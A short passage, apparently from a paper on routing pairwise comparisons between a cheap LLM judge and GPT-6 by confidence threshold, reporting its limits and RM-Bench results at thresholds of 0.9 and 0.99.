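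The method depends on the cheap judge having low confidence when it is wrong. It cannot fix errors that both judges make, or errors that the cheap judge makes with high confidence. On RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, the combination scored one point below GPT-6 at a threshold of 0.9. Raising the threshold to 0.99 closed the gap but sent 76% of the pairs to GPT-6.
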